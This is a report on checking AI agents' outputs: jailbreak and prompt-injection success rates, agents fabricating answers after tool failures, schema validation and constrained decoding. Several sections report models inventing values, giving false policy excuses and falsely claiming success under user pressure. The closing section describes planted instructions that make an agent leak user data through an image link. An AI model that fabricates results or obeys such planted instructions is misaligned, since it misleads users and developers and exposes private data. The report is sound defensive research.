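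The evidence for better protection is weaker because it rests on very few flaws. At the first row's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 flaws on average, and luck alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours, and none found a way to get answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. But the researchers changed the rewards and questions between some of the tests, and the attackers' skill may also have varied.

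The one flaw in 198,000 attempts took 30 hours to find, but anyone who knew it could then have used it repeatedly until Anthropic fixed it. The result therefore shouldn't be read as a success rate of one in 198,000. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) concludes that a well-resourced attacker can evade deployed classifiers while keeping nearly all of the model's ability.

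A low refusal rate is easier to achieve when the forbidden subject is narrow. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had broader safeguards because it was skilled in areas such as cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company set these safeguards cautiously and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. A session can contain many queries, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%. When the safeguards triggered, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, replied instead.

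The safeguards also determine who can use the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone because it has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

### Current results for planted instructions

Developers now publish how often planted instructions succeed against a model when they release it. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's results, with and without safeguards, for Claude Opus 4.8, which was released in May 2026. Claude Opus 5 followed two months later, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compares the two models on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. TechRepublic reports OpenAI's August results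 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent without safeguards | 31.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent with safeguards | 0.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 0% across 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests | 3.77% of attempts |

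The Opus 4.8 results are the most useful for judging safeguards because both rows use the same model. The safeguards reduced successful attacks by a factor of about 60. But an attack succeeds in these tests when the agent follows the planted instructions, often by taking an action, so the figures don't measure how often a check on the final reply would catch an attack.

The 0% for Opus 5 is impressive, but if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those an agent would meet, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The Gray Swan result shows that some attacks work elsewhere. If the 15 attempts were independent, the 2.0% would correspond to about 0.13% per attempt, close to the 0.1% in the calculation above.

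OpenAI's results show that planted instructions can be much harder to resist than direct attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, which OpenAI generated with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find weaknesses. The two tests used different attacks and settings, so the 0.05% and 3.77% figures can't be compared precisely. TechRepublic also cautions that these are attack success rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

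Anthropic reduced one simulated attacker's success rate to about 1% with the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, but still called this a "meaningful risk" and said that no browser agent was immune. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

### The 508 attempts on GOV.UK Chat

The 508 jailbreak attempts that GOV.UK Chat stopped made up about 2% of the questions in its two pilots. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for jailbreaks could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within about 120 tries.

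The 508 attempts were probably not independent. Someone trying to trick a chatbot may repeat an attempt several times in a row with small changes, so they may have come from far fewer people and ideas.

The total also combines two versions of the assistant. The Government Digital Service made significant changes between the web pilot and the app pilot, and only 2,670 of the roughly 26,500 questions came from the app. If jailbreak attempts were equally common in both pilots, only about 50 of them tested the later version. Even if none of those 50 succeeded, the true success rate could be up to about 6%. In a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that the system had prevented every attempt in the October 2025 pilot, but she did not say how many there were.

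Attackers who failed in the pilot can return with better methods, but the assistant draws its answers only from published GOV.UK guidance, so outsiders have little opportunity to plant instructions in what it reads. The pilot record shows that the defences stopped the attacks the public happened to try, which doesn't guarantee that they will stop the next 508.

### Two incidents at Anthropic

In June 2026, a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic added this classifier only after the technique was known. Before then, an output check could have caught the attack if it had recognised the resulting text as harmful. If 1% of attempts still got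 through and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 69 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

A reply that looks like a successful jailbreak may not be one. After a researcher made a separate claim about Fable 5 in June, Anthropic examined the examples and found that some had not come from the model, SecurityWeek reports. The company said the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but anyone who counts successful attacks also has to judge what each reply actually gave away.

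In the other incident, the output check was off, so getting past it took no clever prompt. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. However well the classifiers had performed against skilled attackers elsewhere, they could not catch a dangerous reply in those exchanges.

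## What happens when a tool returns something unexpected?

Tools also return bad or missing data when nobody is attacking. The agent still has to write a reply when a database times out, a search finds nothing, a stock count is a day old, a file is only partly read, or a field contains garbage.

Suppose the shop's order database breaks while a customer is asking about a refund. The agent can honestly reply that it couldn't look up the refund, or it can fabricate an amount. Which it does depends heavily on whether the tool's response explicitly reports the failure.

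### Failures that arrive marked as successful

A tool usually returns a status along with its content. In a signalled failure, the status shows an error, such as a timeout. In an unsignalled failure, the status is "ok" (on the web, usually the code 200), but the content is missing, out of date or wrong.

Even when a tool reports an error, it may be unclear whether the action happened. If the refund tool times out, it may have issued the refund before the connection dropped. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that a timeout alone does not show that an action failed. An honest reply would say that the agent could not confirm the refund, rather than that no refund was issued.

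Silent failures, which produce no error signal, can be much harder to notice. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites an incident in which an agent mistook a stored copy of a web error page for real content and wrote a confident analysis of it. On that system, 70% of silent failures were first discovered by a person reading the output.

Such failures are common in real services. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database of professionals for vice-presidents at companies of a certain size. The term "vp" returned 28,417 people and "vice_president" returned none, both with a success code. An agent that guessed the second term could tell its user that no such people exist. When the researchers wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the size and returned 160,884 people, the same number as when no size was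 given.

The researchers sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. If a service's schema listed the permitted values or formats, the service correctly reported an error in all 111 cases. If the rule appeared only in a written description, the request failed silently in 44 of 61 cases. Twelve language models then used these services for ordinary tasks. They detected 12% of the silent failures and repaired none. In 41% of cases they told the user that something did not exist when it did, and in 12% they invented a figure.

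*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared explicit errors with plausible wrong values by breaking one tool call in each of a set of multi-step tasks. Six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, so some of the 58.8% may not reflect real detection. Telling an agent to check each result made no measurable difference.

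### 1,024 lookups that could not succeed

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents tell the user after a failed lookup. The test has 1,024 items from 16 fictional systems, such as a bank, an airline and a hospital. Each item asks for an exact value that only a tool can supply. The software makes the model call the tool, then returns an unusable response, however often the model tries again. The correct reply is always to say that the lookup failed.

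A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave each reply one of four labels. Suppose the user asks for an account balance and the tool returns "#Zx!!":

- An honest report tells the user that the service returned an unreadable value.
- An unfaithful refusal withholds the value but gives a false reason, for instance that the agent cannot access balances.
- A hedged reply gives a value with a warning that it may be wrong.
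- A fabrication gives a value without a warning. The value may be an invented balance or the garbage itself.

The researchers counted fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest. In 336 items, the question was outside the tool's stated purpose, so a refusal that gave this reason could be true. The main results therefore cover the other 688 items.

The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was told to base its answer on the value the tool returned. It gave 97 dishonest replies (14.10%) across eight failure types with 86 items each.

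| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A response that stops before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0% |
| A timeout | error | 0% |

The model gave no dishonest replies on the 172 items with signalled failures. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, and under a different prompt the model did give one dishonest reply to each type of signalled failure. Unsignalled failures produced dishonest replies far more often, 18.8% of the time. The overall rate is lower only because a quarter of the items had signalled failures, so a product with a different mix of failures would have a different overall rate.

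The 45.3% is easy to misread because "your balance is [REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication. A customer would probably notice that something was wrong with that reply, but not with an invented balance.

Removing the instruction to rely on the tool lowered the overall rate only to 10.17%. Sethi and colleagues also tried the standard prompts of three widely used software kits for building agents. All three produced dishonest replies. CrewAI had the highest rate, 24.67%, although the test procedure there was slightly different. The researchers read the prompts of nine such kits and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

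They repeated part of the test on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The instruction to rely on the tool increased fabrication in all three, by 6 to 17 percentage points. None of the four models was among the strongest available in 2026.

Unfaithful refusals were rare in this test, but some prompts make them more common. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave older GPT-4o and Llama 3 models empty or broken tool responses. Adding a standard instruction to protect privacy and data security raised the share of invented policy excuses from 0.25% to 3.95%. Most of these excuses concerned medical records. An output check could easily pass such a reply because it looks like a legitimate policy refusal, and the developer would not learn that the tool was broken.

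### A status line before the answer

The most effective remedy that Sethi and colleagues tested was a short addition to the prompt. Before its answer, the model must write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", choosing FAILED whenever the tool returned no usable value. The addition corrected 92 replies and made one worse, reducing dishonest replies from 97 to 6 (0.87%).

Two other instructions, which told the model to verify the tool's response but gave it no status for reporting failure, lowered the rate to 4.51% and 6.54%. The researchers conclude that a model needs a permitted alternative to answering. The most effective instruction also lists several kinds of unusable response, including redacted placeholders and unreadable text, which closely match the failures in the test. It may help less with failures it doesn't list.

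The remedy also worked, though less completely, when the researchers added it to the three software kits' prompts. On the half of the systems held out for testing, CrewAI's rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09%.

A pattern check can read the status line without another model call. Between 99.7% and 99.9% of the replies marked FAILED were honest, while nearly half of the replies with no status line were fabricated. A developer can therefore set the output check to block any reply without the line, and count the FAILED lines to find broken tools.

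The 99.7% is not a catch rate, because the pattern check passes any reply in which the model accepts a bad value and writes OK. Every tool in the test was broken, so the results also don't show how often the model would write FAILED after a successful lookup, which a developer would need to know to estimate the false-block rate.

### False replies after an open error

Models can also misreport a signalled failure, especially when the user pushes for an answer. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave models 100 tasks in which the tool had visibly failed. In some, the user demanded a choice between fixed answers or asked the model to hide the failure. Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed success in 34.0% of its replies and GPT-5.6 Terra in 25.0%. Among the three main models, the rate was 85.0% when the user demanded a choice and near zero when the request was neutral. This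 is consistent with the previous study, which found almost no dishonesty after signalled failures when the questions put no pressure on the model.

The remedy was similar too. When the prompt required separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action, false claims of success fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Useful replies rose from 74.9% to 98.8% across all six models tested, so the models weren't avoiding false claims just by refusing to help. But this test also lacked any working tools.

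Woo and colleagues found the same problem in a very small test of a coding agent. A data service explicitly refused access, but the agent wrote a file of results anyway in two of six runs with one model and three of six with another. When the software restated the error in a new message and added an instruction to inform the user, the agent did so in all 12 runs and wrote no files.

### Half a table and a confident total

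An agent sometimes has enough data to calculate an answer but not enough to calculate the correct one. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied this in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, writing 30 multi-step tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. They introduced nine types of fault, always leaving another way to reach the right answer. Four agents completed 2,100 runs with faults, and Claude Opus 5.5 compared their final answers with the known correct ones.

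| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

The researchers counted any wrong value as a fabrication, so the 6–26% range may include ordinary mistakes unrelated to the fault.

In one case, an agent had to find the total revenue across all the rows of a table. The tool returned only half of the rows, without an error. The agent added them up and replied that the total across all rows was 32,000, when the correct total was 48,750. It had added real numbers correctly, but wrongly presented the result as the total for the whole table.

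Cut-off data of this kind led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, more than any other fault. The true effect is probably larger, because the fault left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. When the operating system denied permission to open a file, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and honestly reported failure in 78.1%.

To test whether the content of the tool's response caused the difference, the researchers made the same tool calls fail in three ways. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a refusal.

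This seems to contradict Sethi and colleagues, who found that cut-off responses were the least harmful of the unsignalled failures. But their responses stopped before the requested value, so the model could detect that it was missing. When a table is cut off halfway, the model can still add up the remaining numbers without detecting that any are missing.

Agents seldom questioned the partial data. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, they repeated the faulty call at most once. Telling agents never to fabricate reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but did not help with cut-off data. Such an instruction can't help an agent that hasn't noticed that anything is missing. Without step-by-step reasoning, fabrication rose to 25.6%.

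### An answer check in four stages

Kaynar and colleagues also built a system, the Monitor, to catch these answers. An early version asked an LLM judge whether the final answer was a fabrication. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The judge had no way to verify most of the answers, so the researchers moved most of the work into ordinary code:

1. The code finds the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If none of them appears there, it rejects the answer.
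2. If the answer contains no value that the code can check, the code asks the agent to restate its result and checks again.
3. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, the code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. It rejects the answer if the results differ. This stage runs before the first one can reject anything, because a correct total often appears in no tool output.
4. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks only whether the answer addresses the question.

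A rejected answer goes back to the agent with instructions, and the agent may revise it once. A false rejection therefore does less damage than it would if the check withheld the answer. The first stage is lenient because one matching value is enough to avoid rejection, even if another value is wrong.

The Monitor also supervises the agent's work before the final answer. After a tool error, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews each step and can instruct the agent to change its approach. The complete system reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. These figures include the effect of supervision, so they don't measure the answer check alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often with the Monitor but also gave fewer correct answers.

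On cut-off data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, partly because the supervision starts after an error and cut-off data doesn't produce one. The Monitor never acted in 224 of 324 such runs.

The other reason is that the wrong answer matches the incomplete data. The third stage adds up the rows the agent received and gets the same total, 32,000, so the answer passes. The first stage then has no basis for rejecting the total. The second stage does not apply, because the answer contains a value. The language model in the fourth stage finds that the answer addresses the question. Any grounding check, however accurate, has this problem if it uses only the same half of the table.

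### Do newer models notice?

The agents in that study were not the strongest models of late 2026, and even the best performer, DeepSeek-V4, fabricated in 27.2% of runs with cut-off data. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine other models or versions, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even when warned that tools might fail, the models recovered on average from 81% of temporary explicit errors but only about 28% of temporary hidden ones.

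In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested three GPT-5.6 models as agents. The models had to find how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The server sometimes ignored a condition or made a similar mistake, but still returned a plausible count with a success code. GPT-5.6 Sol reported a wrong count in 89.4% of the runs with such faults, Terra in 62.3% and Luna in 59.0%.

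Sol was the most accurate of the three when the server worked properly, at 98.6%, but its greater skill did not protect it from a bad count. The test is hard because an agent can't detect the fault from a single response and has to send further queries to find it.

There is little evidence on still newer models. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) found that extra advice about tool faults did not improve Claude Opus 5.5's results, but the comparison covers only three related tasks.

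### Checking the tool's result

To detect wrong data from a tool, a check has to compare the data with something else. For the half-read table, the software could get the row count from the database and compare it with the number of rows received. If they differ, it could withhold the partial table before the agent calculates anything.

Dip and colleagues built a system called SilentGuard that makes comparisons of this kind. Suppose a shop stocks 120 blue jackets, of which 45 are large. The number of large blue jackets plus the number of blue jackets that are not large must equal the number of blue jackets: 45 + 75 = 120. If the service ignores size, all three queries return 120, and 120 + 120 does not equal 120. SilentGuard runs the extra queries itself and repeats the failed call once. The researchers compared different uses of the result:

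| Wrong answers after a hidden fault | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

A warning was nearly enough for Sol, but most of the other models often reported the suspect count anyway. Withholding the count worked for every model. An LLM judge without the results of the extra queries was almost useless, even when it could block an answer. The open models still gave wrong answers in 70.8% of runs. When the same judge had those results, the rate fell to 6.1%.

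SilentGuard mostly prevents wrong answers without finding the right ones. After a fault, the open models replied in 95.8% of runs that the count could not be determined. The researchers estimate that if a quarter of lookups were faulty, agents using SilentGuard would answer 67% of questions and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without it, they would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those answers wrong.

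The equation also misses faults that affect all the counts consistently. In a test of the software without a model, wrong answers on six new types of fault fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

Other checks look for signs of trouble in a single tool response. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM toolkit that uses a language model to find messages such as "Service under maintenance" in responses with a success code. Panthi and Abdelfattah's check learns rules from normal responses, such as that a price is always positive. It flagged 79.6% of hidden faults in one set of difficult tasks and raised false alarms on 1.39% of normal results. But when Dip and colleagues tried the same method on plausible wrong counts, it raised an alarm in only 3.5% of runs with faults.

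A tool's owner can sometimes remove the fault. One service's description gave only examples of the search terms it accepted, and models used a wrong term in all 88 attempts. After Li, Guo and colleagues listed every permitted term in the schema, the models made no such mistake in 89 attempts.

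## What goes wrong when a reply is badly formed?

A schema can apply to an agent's replies as well as its requests to tools. Many agents' replies are read by another program, which may reject or misread a reply because of one wrong character. Replies meant for people can be badly formed too. Format errors are usually easier to check for than false statements, because many format rules are decidable policies, like the ban on 16-digit numbers.

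Suppose the shop's agent ends each refund case by writing a record in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. The shop's website stores the record and shows its message to the customer:

```
{"order": "A1047", "status": "refunded", "amount": 42.00,
 "message": "We have refunded £42 to your card."}
```

### Six kinds of format fault

- Unreadable data: a program can't parse the record, which means splitting it into fields and values. The model may have left out a comma or written "Here is your record:" before the opening brace.
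- Wrong fields or types: the record parses, but a field is missing or holds the wrong kind of value, such as the text "£42" instead of the number 42.
- Cut-off replies: the model reaches its length limit and the reply stops partway.
- Garbled text: the reply contains stray characters or words in the wrong language.
- Visible internal markup: the customer sees text meant for software, such as the raw record with its braces. The "retrieval_status" line that Sethi and colleagues added to replies would be another example if the program forgot to remove it.
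- Unsafe markup: the reply contains code or an image link that the customer's browser will act on.

Small models still make simple formatting errors that break parsing. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) tested several of them on turning doctors' notes into JSON. A very common error was wrapping the record in code-block markers. Two models did this consistently, but gpt-oss-20b did it only occasionally, so a developer who tried a few notes might have missed it. Llama 3.2 left several commas out of two records. A program can safely strip a known wrapper, but it has to guess where missing commas belong.

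### One refund record in four steps

The shop can check the refund record in this order:

1. Parse it. If the program can't split the text into fields and values, the record fails.
2. Validate it against the schema. The order and message must be text, the amount must be a number, the status must be "refunded" or "refused", and there must be no other fields.
3. Test it against business rules. The order must belong to this customer, and the amount must match what the refund tool reported.
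4. Clean the message for display, so that the browser treats it as text and not as code.

Now suppose the agent writes 420.00 as the amount and "We have refunded £420 to your card" as the message. The record parses, and every field has the right type, so it also passes the schema. It fails the business rules because the refund tool reported £42. The developer could add a maximum of £500 to the schema, but £420 would still pass because the correct amount depends on the order.

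The rule about the amount doesn't check the message. A record with 42.00 in the amount field and "£420" in the message would pass the first three steps and mislead the customer. To avoid this, the shop's program could write the message itself, using the amount it has already checked.

A schema can also be too strict. Cohere's *Validating Outputs*, a guide for developers, has a model extract a patient's details from a doctor's note about a rash on the "face & hair". The schema allows only one affected area, chosen from head, face, neck and chest. The model writes "Face & Head", the check rejects it, and on a second attempt the model writes "Face". That record passes but omits part of what the doctor wrote. A field that accepted several areas would have kept it.

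### Valid orders for the wrong food

In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) measured how often a record passes the schema but breaks business rules. Li wrote 300 restaurant requests for a menu of seven items. Some asked for things that weren't on the menu, and others conflicted with the customer's allergy or diet. Four models turned each request into a JSON order, and ordinary code compared the order with the correct one. The table shows the results for the runs in which the provider's software enforced the schema.

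| Model | Orders that fit the schema | Orders handled correctly | Orders accepted that should not have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

For example, one request was "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries." The Qwen model should have rejected this, but it accepted the fries with cheese sauce. When a customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, the model ordered avocado in both.

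Enforcing the schema helped some models. Without enforcement, only 68.7% of Llama's orders fitted the schema, and it wrongly accepted 13.3% of requests, compared with 8.3% with enforcement. GPT-OSS-120B already followed the schema every time, and enforcement made no significant difference to its share of correct orders.

The grading was strict, since leaving out a default size counted as an error, and the models were small or fairly old. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a current model would perform in a real restaurant. But a schema check would still miss these faults if a better model made them. Li recommends checking each order against the menu and safety rules before anything acts on it, and blocking any order that doesn't pass.

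### Ruling out tokens while the model writes

The schema enforcement in that test took place while the model was writing. The usual technique is constrained decoding, which prevents the model from choosing any token (the word or piece of a word it adds in one step) that would break the format. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general procedure. Before the software samples each token, a separate program checks whether adding each possible token to the text so far could still lead to a valid record. It gives every token that fails this check a probability of zero.

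Suppose the refund record has reached the amount. The model gives a probability of 60% to the digit 4, 30% to a quotation mark, which would begin a piece of text, and 10% to the digit 9. The schema requires a number, so the program removes the quotation mark. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.7, and the software divides each by that total:

0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 86% for the 4, and 0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 14% for the 9.

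Enforcing a schema guarantees that the amount will be a number, but it makes wrong digits more likely as well as the correct one. Some replies that would have failed parsing or validation will now pass both with a false amount. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found this shift in tests of small models, where enforcing a schema made more records valid but turned some errors into wrong answers in valid records.

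Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that the technique can't make a correct answer less likely, under certain conditions. Take a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning, and let P be the probability that the unconstrained model then writes the correct answer. At each step t of that answer, let Z_t be the total probability of the permitted tokens. With constrained decoding, the probability of the correct answer becomes

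P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where T is the number of tokens. No Z_t is greater than 1, so the result is never smaller than P.

The proof also requires the correct answer to fit the schema. Suppose the refund tool times out, so nobody knows whether the money was sent. The shop's schema allows only "refunded" and "refused", and constrained decoding would force the agent to choose one of them. Adding "unconfirmed" would let the agent answer honestly, much as the FAILED status did in the tests by Sethi and colleagues.

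Several earlier studies found that models reason less accurately under constrained decoding. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of that loss to differences in the prompts and output formats that those studies compared. In one test, six models had to join the last letters of people's names. With the same prompt and reasoning, constraining the final answer raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points. Models can still do worse when they have to write the reasoning itself inside a JSON record, so developers may get better results by letting the agent reason in ordinary prose and constraining only the final record.

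Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. Between 78.6% and 100% of their records fitted the schema without constrained decoding, and all of them did with it. Two models had written prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", and constrained decoding corrected all of these errors.

The schema couldn't correct a misunderstanding of the task. When asked to search the web and then send an email, the smallest model requested only the search, which the schema accepted because it allowed a list with one action. Another model requested both actions, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." That record was valid, and it got full marks because the scoring tested only whether the required fields were present.

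### Where the guarantee stops

OpenAI offers schema enforcement on models from GPT-4o onwards, and Anthropic introduced it in November 2025, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* tells developers that they don't need to validate the format of replies, but goes on to list two exceptions, refusals and replies that reach the length limit. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guarantees the format "in most cases" and describes several gaps:

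- If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. The response still arrives with the success code 200, so the program has to read the stop reason, a separate field that records why the model stopped writing.
- If the reply reaches its length limit, the record may be incomplete. The stop reason reports this as well.
- The capitalisation of a listed value may change. A status of "Partly refunded" could come back as "Partly Refunded", which a program that compares the two exactly would not recognise.
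- The software doesn't enforce numerical limits while the model writes. If the schema sets a minimum of 100, Anthropic's developer kit removes the limit from the schema, mentions it in the field's description, and can check the number afterwards.

So a reply still needs checking after generation, even if only for its format. The stop reason also helps with ordinary prose, where a cut-off can be harder to detect. A record without its closing brace won't parse, but "You can return the jacket" looks complete even if the next words would have been "only if it is faulty".

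Software can also prevent cut-off records by making the model finish within the length limit. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) tested a rule that allows only tokens that leave enough room to complete the record. Under tight limits, a small model produced 90 valid records out of 90 with the rule and 3 out of 90 without it.

But the valid records were not always complete. For a conference with three attendees, the record listed only one, named just "Dr.", when the limit was 48 tokens, and none when it was 32. A program reading the empty list would treat the conference as having no attendees. An invalid record would have failed to parse, and the program could have requested another.

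### How often current models break the format

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a schema in the prompt, without enforcing it, and asked them to extract answers from 5,000 sets of passages. GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time, and the median model 97.5%. GPT-OSS-20B followed it only 85.8% of the time, mostly because 13.2% of its replies didn't parse.

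*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 2,761 extraction tasks with strict schema enforcement turned off, and 98.8% of its records followed the schema. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used an LLM judge to grade 486,620 answers, each in a record with the same three fields. At least 99.99% of those records were valid, rounded to two decimal places. A short, fixed record format is probably easier to follow than thousands of different ones.

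| Test | Records that follow the schema | Faulty records in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 99.97% | 30 |
| Singh and colleagues, median model | 97.5% | 2,500 |
| Singh and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 14,200 |
| *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.8% | 1,200 |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, open-ended answers | 99.99% | about 10 |

Wrong values were much more common than format errors. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, no model got more than 83.0% of the individual values right. That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the reference answer was "American". But one record gave a product's target age range as "25 to 35" when the people in the meeting had said 15 to 35, an error that only a comparison with the transcript could reveal.

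The researchers also tried schema enforcement on 115 meeting transcripts. The share of records that followed the schema rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The 2,048-token limit on each reply may have cut some records off. Whatever the cause, the result is a good reason to keep validating records after turning enforcement on.

Some schemas can't be enforced. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* counted 245 cases in which a provider rejected the schema itself, most often because it was too large or complex to compile. The developer then has to simplify the schema or rely on the prompt and a later check.

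### Thai characters in English replies

A fault in the servers that run a model can also garble its text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three such faults made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025.

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to some of its servers. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. A developer who had tested an agent the week before would have had no warning, because neither the agent's instructions nor the model had changed.

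An output check could have caught many of these replies. A few lines of code can detect Thai characters in a reply that should be in English, although the developer would need to allow exceptions such as the name of a Thai restaurant. Code that doesn't parse is just as easy to detect. The shop's schema would not have helped, because its message field accepts any characters.

The other two faults were less obvious, because a fluent but poorer answer would pass any check of its format. One sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. The other sent requests to servers set up for much longer conversations, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

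Anthropic says its own evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. A developer who runs such a test on every reply can count the failures each day, and a sudden rise could reveal a server fault before the provider announces it.

### Images and links that leak data

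Text that is harmless in a database can be dangerous in a browser, because web pages mix text with instructions to the browser. If a program inserts a reply into a page unchanged, the browser may run code that the model wrote. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, advises developers to treat a model's output with as much suspicion as text from an unknown user.

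The main precaution is to encode the reply for the place where it will appear. On a web page, the program replaces "<" with a code that makes the browser display the character instead of treating it as the start of an instruction. A database query needs different precautions, so the program should encode the text just before using it.

Even an ordinary image can leak data. Microsoft (2025) describes how an attacker could plant instructions that make the agent add an image to its reply. The image's web address points to the attacker's server and contains some of the user's private data. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends the address, including the data, to that server.

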